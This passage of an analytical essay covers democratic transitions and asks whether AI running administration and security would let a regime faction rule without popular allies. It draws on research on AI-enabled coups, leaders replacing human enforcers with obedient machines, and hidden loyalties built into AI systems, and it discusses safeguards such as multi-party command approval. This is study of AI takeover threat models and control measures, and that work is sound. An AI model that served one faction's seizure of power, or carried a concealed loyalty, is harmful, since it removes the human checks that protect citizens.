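In a talk published in the National Research Council's *Getting to Democracy* (1991), Karl asked whether the new democracies would last. According to Welsh, she and Schmitter tentatively concluded that pacts and impositions succeeded most often, because the old rulers kept some control over events, and that reforms and revolutions from below did worse. They warned that Eastern Europe might turn out differently.

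In *The Fourth Wave* (2002), Michael McFaul pointed out that scholars had based their ideas about transitions on southern Europe and Latin America simply because those regions changed first. He found that in the postcommunist countries, democracy did best where democrats were strong enough to impose it, and pacts between evenly matched sides were less important.

Munck and Leff (1997), in *Modes of Transition and Democratization*, compared countries in both regions to find the link between a transition and what followed. They emphasized what a transition leaves behind, such as the balance among competing elites, the new rules, and the losers' willingness to accept them. They wrote less than a decade after the communist regimes fell, too early to measure how long the democracies would survive.

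Later statistical studies had more years of data. In *Democratic Transitions* (2014), Sujian Guo and Gary Stradiotto reported that democracies lasted longer and were of higher quality when rulers and opposition had negotiated the transition. Mohammad Ali Kadivar seemed to find the opposite in *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018). He studied 112 new democracies in 80 countries and found that the longer people had mobilized before the transition, the more likely democracy was to survive. He argues that people have to build organizations to sustain a long unarmed campaign, and that these organizations later supply the new government with leaders and keep a check on it.

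The two findings can both be true, because Guo and Stradiotto classify how a transition ended, while Kadivar measures how long people had campaigned before it. Poland had years of mobilization followed by round-table talks. Solidarity could bargain because it had spent much of the decade organizing, and the same organization could fill a cabinet in September 1989. But countries with strong unions and parties may be better at campaigning, bargaining and keeping a democracy. If so, an effect of these older organizations would be wrongly attributed to the type of transition.

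Haggard and Kaufman found that fewer than a third of democratic breakdowns between 1980 and 2000 came from conflict between elites and masses, which is a further reason not to blame popular demands. More often, the conflict was between rival elites, and in many cases a faction of the army overthrew the elected government.

The eight countries do not show that any one type of transition leads to more lasting democracy. Portugal had the most turbulent transition and has remained a democracy for half a century. Hungary had one of the most carefully negotiated transitions, and it was the only one of the eight on Levitsky and Way's list of competitive authoritarian regimes in 2019. Its negotiators in 1989 left a constitution that two-thirds of parliament could change. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won just over half the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats, which let it write a new constitution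 without any other party's consent.

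## Would rival factions need popular allies if AI ran administration and security?

Every transition described so far took place in a state that needed large numbers of people to collect taxes, run offices and patrol streets. Softliners who looked outside the regime for allies turned to people who could withhold something the state needed. Artificial intelligence (AI) might change this if software and robots took over most of this work. A faction that controlled them could perhaps defeat its rivals and govern without asking the public for anything.

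No government has automated its administration and security to the extent this question assumes, so any answer has to rely on past transitions, the much more limited systems governments use now, and reasoning about systems that don't yet exist.

### What allies supplied

Popular allies gave softliners at least six things. The table gives one case of each and suggests whether AI could take its place.

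| What allies supplied | Example | Could AI replace it, and for whom? | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and legitimacy | Taiwan's voters gave Lee Teng-hui a mandate that his party rivals lacked | Hardly, but a faction might stop needing it | Nobody whose cooperation the faction needs cares whether it has a mandate |
| The power to stop work | Poland's government needed Solidarity because the union could call strikes | Yes, for whoever controls the machines | Machines can do physical work as well as office work |
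| Doubt about whether troops would obey | South Korean generals advised against martial law in 1987 | AI could remove the doubt, for whoever commands the force | Machines replace soldiers and police, and carry out orders that people might refuse |
| Staff to run the state | Portugal's officers brought party leaders into the government in 1974 | Yes, for a faction that controls the systems | The systems work reliably, and the faction can trust the engineers who maintain them |
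| Information about real support | The opposition's count showed that Pinochet had lost in Chile | Partly, for any faction with access to the data | People reveal their views even when they fear punishment |
| Protection after leaving office | Spain's left voted for the amnesty of 1977 | Not for a faction that hands over the systems | The systems enforce a bargain even against the people who control them |

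Legitimacy is hard to manufacture because it depends on what other people believe. A faction can use AI to write propaganda, but an election result can sway a wavering general because the winners could not dictate it. If AI ran the security forces and a ruler had no generals to persuade, the ruler would have less use for legitimacy.

An automated force that obeyed every order would end any doubt about whether troops would obey. Softliners who did not command that force would lose the advantage this doubt had given them without any effort on their part.

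Chile's parallel vote count had an effect because it was public. An accurate forecast from an AI system might warn a ruler privately, but it would not have that effect.

### Why rulers might need people less

Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, labor and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive, and that it restrains dictatorships too. In their account, a government that does too much harm to its army, police or intelligence services, or to the part of the population it recruits them from, risks a revolt or a refusal to defend it. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse particular orders. If machines replaced most of the people in these forces, both restraints would weaken.

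Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the social elite, and has less reason to consult anyone else. Oil states show what can happen when a government needs fewer taxpayers, but they still employ human soldiers and police, so they aren't evidence of what happens when it needs fewer soldiers.

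In 2025 Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report notes that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, a leader could replace them with systems that obeyed him alone. He could even replace the people who had helped him to power. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, because machines could do the strikers' jobs.

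This argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that these abilities were far beyond those of existing systems, but plausible within five or ten years. They do not assume that such systems would obey one person, because they expect strong pressure to make government systems follow the law. But they fear that leaders will push for personal control and that a crisis will weaken scrutiny. They also ask what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. Rival factions would raise this problem if a president and a defense minister both claimed the right to give orders.

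*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) examines why elites widened the vote. Rulers could raise mass armies more easily if they gave soldiers political rights, and most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. Employers and governments also came to depend on educated workers, who could bargain for more. Von Knebel argues that AI could reduce the need for both groups. It could also help autocrats process information, make coups against them less likely, favor the people least scrupulous about using AI, and increase inequality.

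The point about inequality is the weakest of these, since Haggard and Kaufman found that many recent transitions took place in very unequal countries. The argument about armies and workers concerns pressures that build up over decades, while softliners in a succession crisis are more likely to be thinking about next week's strike than about the long-term value of educated workers. But a state that no longer needed its workers would also have less to fear from a strike.

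### What governments' systems do now

Autocrats can use AI to watch their subordinates or to replace them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) gives examples of both. In China, a system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials it monitored objected, and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019.

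Governments have so far mostly made announcements about replacing officials with AI. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, would run half of federal government operations within two years. Neither statement concerns soldiers or shows that a government can run without the people it plans to dismiss.

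Finding opponents among the general public is harder than checking officials' accounts. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police investigate. Setting it high misses real opponents, while setting it low flags more innocent people, who then have a grievance. Suppose a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged will be a threat.

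Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI cannot remove the dilemma. The arithmetic alone does not establish this, because a system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would produce about one false alarm. Their stronger reasons are that citizens who learn what a system looks for will change their behavior, and that local officials will distort the data to please their superiors. During the COVID-19 pandemic, China assigned people color codes that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest.

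Repression also spoils the data AI systems learn from. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study of this "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", which used an experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The study found that AI was less accurate at identifying material to censor where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people revealed what they really thought, and more data did not easily solve the problem. Rulers who relied on such systems would therefore know least about public opinion during a crisis, when they would be most likely to disagree about how to respond to it.

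These limits matter less inside the regime. Suppose a system with the same 99 percent accuracy scores 1,000 senior officials, 100 of whom are disloyal. It would identify 99 of them and wrongly flag nine loyal officials, and investigators could check all 108 cases. Officials will hide their views too, so real accuracy would be lower, but the search is much easier when disloyalty is common and the group is small.

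Nagawa (2026) explains in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI tools can combine records that agencies once kept separately, helping leaders identify and punish officials they consider disloyal. In Przeworski's first model, insiders break ranks only when they expect enough colleagues to do the same. Surveillance that exposed the first few doubters would keep that expectation low. AI might then prevent softliners from forming a faction long before it could replace the popular allies they would have sought.

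Governments also need people to act on what surveillance finds. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that this is the central weakness of AI-assisted repression, since enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. In Iran, cameras meant to identify women who broke the dress code did not stop violations or prevent a nationwide uprising in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The case supports Lian's claim that repression still depends on people, but it also shows that a regime with enough loyal gunmen may need neither advanced AI nor popular allies.

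In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report that recorded incidents of dissent in China have continued to rise as digital controls have grown. They acknowledge that this count leaves out any protests that surveillance prevented. They also report that the Communist Party still relies on neighborhood committees, local officials and community police. They think AI may help long-established dictatorships less than it helps governments that are becoming authoritarian, because the latter can now buy tools that China spent decades developing.

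Today's AI systems are good at identifying people whom the police already suspect, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for officials to check. They make human agents more effective and easier to supervise, whereas full automation would let a faction do without them.

### Soldiers in Seoul, December 2024

South Korea provided a recent test of whether soldiers obey orders. On the night of December 3, 2024, its elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens gathered outside and legislative staff blocked the entrances, while legislators got in, some by climbing the fence. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn.

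Several officers later testified that they had held back. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said Yoon had ordered him to remove people from the chamber and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

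The soldiers flew to the Assembly, broke windows and entered the building, but most hesitated to use serious force against legislators and civilians. Orders had to pass through many people, any of whom could ask questions or move slowly. The crowd gave the soldiers a reason to hesitate, which made it safer for the crowd to stay.

How soldiers behaved on one night in a democracy is weak evidence of how a dictatorship's troops would behave. These soldiers had grown up under elected governments and knew that courts had convicted Chun Doo-hwan for his seizure of power. In 1980, by contrast, South Korean special forces shot civilians in Gwangju. Together, the two cases suggest that a leader cannot be sure in advance whether soldiers will obey. This uncertainty helps softliners and protesters even if many soldiers would obey.

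An automated force could remove the uncertainty, depending on its design. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that today's militaries expect officers and soldiers to exercise independent judgment in narrow circumstances, and that automation could leave control at a single point. Machines designed to put the president's orders first would not have hesitated in Seoul. If they had been designed to refuse unlawful orders, they might have stopped sooner than the soldiers did, provided somebody had settled beforehand how they would judge whether a declaration of martial law was lawful.

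### An illustration with numbers

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how automation could change the softliners' choice. Let the softliners' own strength be *S* = 2, the hardliners' *H* = 3 and the public's *M* = 5. Let *t* be the share of the state's work that still needs people, so that the public adds *t* × *M* to the side it supports. Control of the state is worth 1, but popular allies demand seats, rights or policies in return for their help, which reduces that value to the softliners by 0.3.

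Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. Without allies, the softliners win with probability 2/5, so fighting is worth 0.40 of the prize to them. With allies, they win with probability (*S* + *tM*)/(*S* + *tM* + *H*) but keep only 0.7 of the prize.

| Share of work needing people (*t*) | Chance of winning with allies | Value with allies | Value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
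| 0.8 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 2.25/5.25 = 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The softliners seek allies only when people do more than 40 percent of the state's work, because below that level the drawbacks of having allies outweigh the benefits.

The public could respond by asking for less. At *t* = 0.8, the softliners would give up as much as 40 percent of the prize for the public's support, but at *t* = 0.05 they would give up no more than about 7 percent. At that lower level, they might still offer subsidies or a few council seats, but they would have no reason to offer a free election. Automation could therefore end the bargains that led to democracy even if it left the public with some allies inside the regime.

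The result changes if the stronger side always wins. Suppose the factions are nearly equal, with *S* = 2.9 and *H* = 3. The softliners would lose alone. With *t* = 0.05, the public adds 0.25, which raises the softliners' side to 3.15, so they win and keep 0.7 of the prize instead of nothing. If the hardliners understand this, they will also make the public an offer, and a population that does hardly any of the state's work could still choose between two offers.

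Contests between human factions often resemble this second version, because officers join the side they expect to win. A demonstration or an election result can start a rush to one side. It would not affect machines that obeyed whoever held command, but it could still influence the few people who decided which commander to back.

The model also holds the public's strength constant. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI also gives activists the means to organize and makes corruption harder for autocrats to hide. If such tools doubled *M* to 10, softliners would do better with allies whenever *t* exceeded 0.2. But at *t* = 0.05, an alliance would still be worth only 0.32 to them, less than the 0.40 they could expect alone. Better organization can offset some automation, but it helps little once the state hardly needs the people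 who are organizing.

### If one faction controls the systems

The two factions might not share control of the AI systems. Security ministries run many of the systems that governments use now, so a faction based in those ministries would have an advantage. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found that centralized systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight, while nobody was clearly responsible for systems divided among several organizations.

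Suppose the hardliners control all the machines and their strength rises from 3 to 30. The softliners' chance of winning alone falls to about 6 percent. In the proportional version of the model, they would now seek popular allies whenever *t* exceeded about 0.19, compared with 0.4 before, but they would gain less from doing so. Even at *t* = 0.8, they would win only one time in six. Most softliners in this position would probably keep quiet.

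If the softliners controlled the AI systems that ran administration and security, they could defeat the hardliners without popular allies, much as Chiang Ching-kuo restrained Taiwan's security services on his own authority. They could then stop liberalization at the point they had planned, even if groups outside the regime organized to push it further.

### If outsiders supply them

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI themselves. Gunitsky expects them to rent it from abroad, and gives the example of a large data center in Abu Dhabi that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The supplier's home government can then cut off access. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut the models off for all customers until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

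A faction that depended on a foreign AI supplier would have to court a company and a foreign government, either of which might matter more to it than the country's own citizens. Such dependence could favor democracy, as American warnings did in South Korea in 1987, or hinder it, as American silence did in Honduras. A foreign supplier that wanted stability or a military base might prefer whichever faction could promise it.

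Dictatorships would also depend on a small number of engineers at home. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who came to decide who ruled Rome. A ruler cannot easily judge the engineers' work, and they might help a rival. But they are few enough to be heard without elections. After Russian technology workers began leaving the country in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidized mortgages, and exempted their firms from taxes. Rulers can buy the loyalty of a few thousand specialists with such privileges, whereas Poland's government could not have bought off millions of Solidarity members one by one.

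Several competing suppliers would make it harder for one faction to control everything. Forethought recommends that democracies buy military AI from more than one provider and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. In a divided dictatorship, the same rules would tend to keep the factions closer to equal, and a small public contribution can be decisive when they are.

### If the factions cannot trust each other

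Automation would make the commitment problem worse. A faction that gives up control of human soldiers may still have friends among them, so the winners must worry about how those soldiers would react to a broken promise. The faction would lose that protection if it handed over an obedient automated force. Forethought also observes that a leader could later replace his own supporters. Officials who expected this would hesitate to help either side, and softliners would hesitate to leave office.

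Factions could try to build guarantees into the AI systems. Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from the control of nuclear weapons: ensuring that forces act only on genuine orders, limiting how much of the force any one point of command can reach, and requiring several parties to approve an order or letting subordinates refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality. Commanders have reason to want the protections against intruders, but they tend to resist rules that restrict their own orders, and such rules usually need their agreement.

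Rival factions might agree to such a rule while neither knew which would later hold command. Chile's junta had a similar arrangement, which required unanimous decisions and kept each service under its own commander. An automated equivalent would divide the machines among several commanders or require more than one faction's consent to use them. Each side would then have to verify that the other had not secretly altered the systems. Forethought warns that hidden loyalties could be very hard to detect, especially if one developer's technology were far ahead of everyone else's.

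Distrust gives factions a reason to bring in popular allies even when they do not need help to win. Solidarity could make Poland's communists keep their word by calling a strike, and the communists needed Solidarity to keep its own promises. But allies can enforce a bargain only while the state needs something from them. Softliners who gave up 0.3 of the prize for support at *t* = 0.8 would be tempted to stop sharing it after *t* had fallen to 0.05. If the public could see this coming, it would put little value on a promise of future elections. It would do better to demand a share of control over the AI systems while the state still needed its labor.
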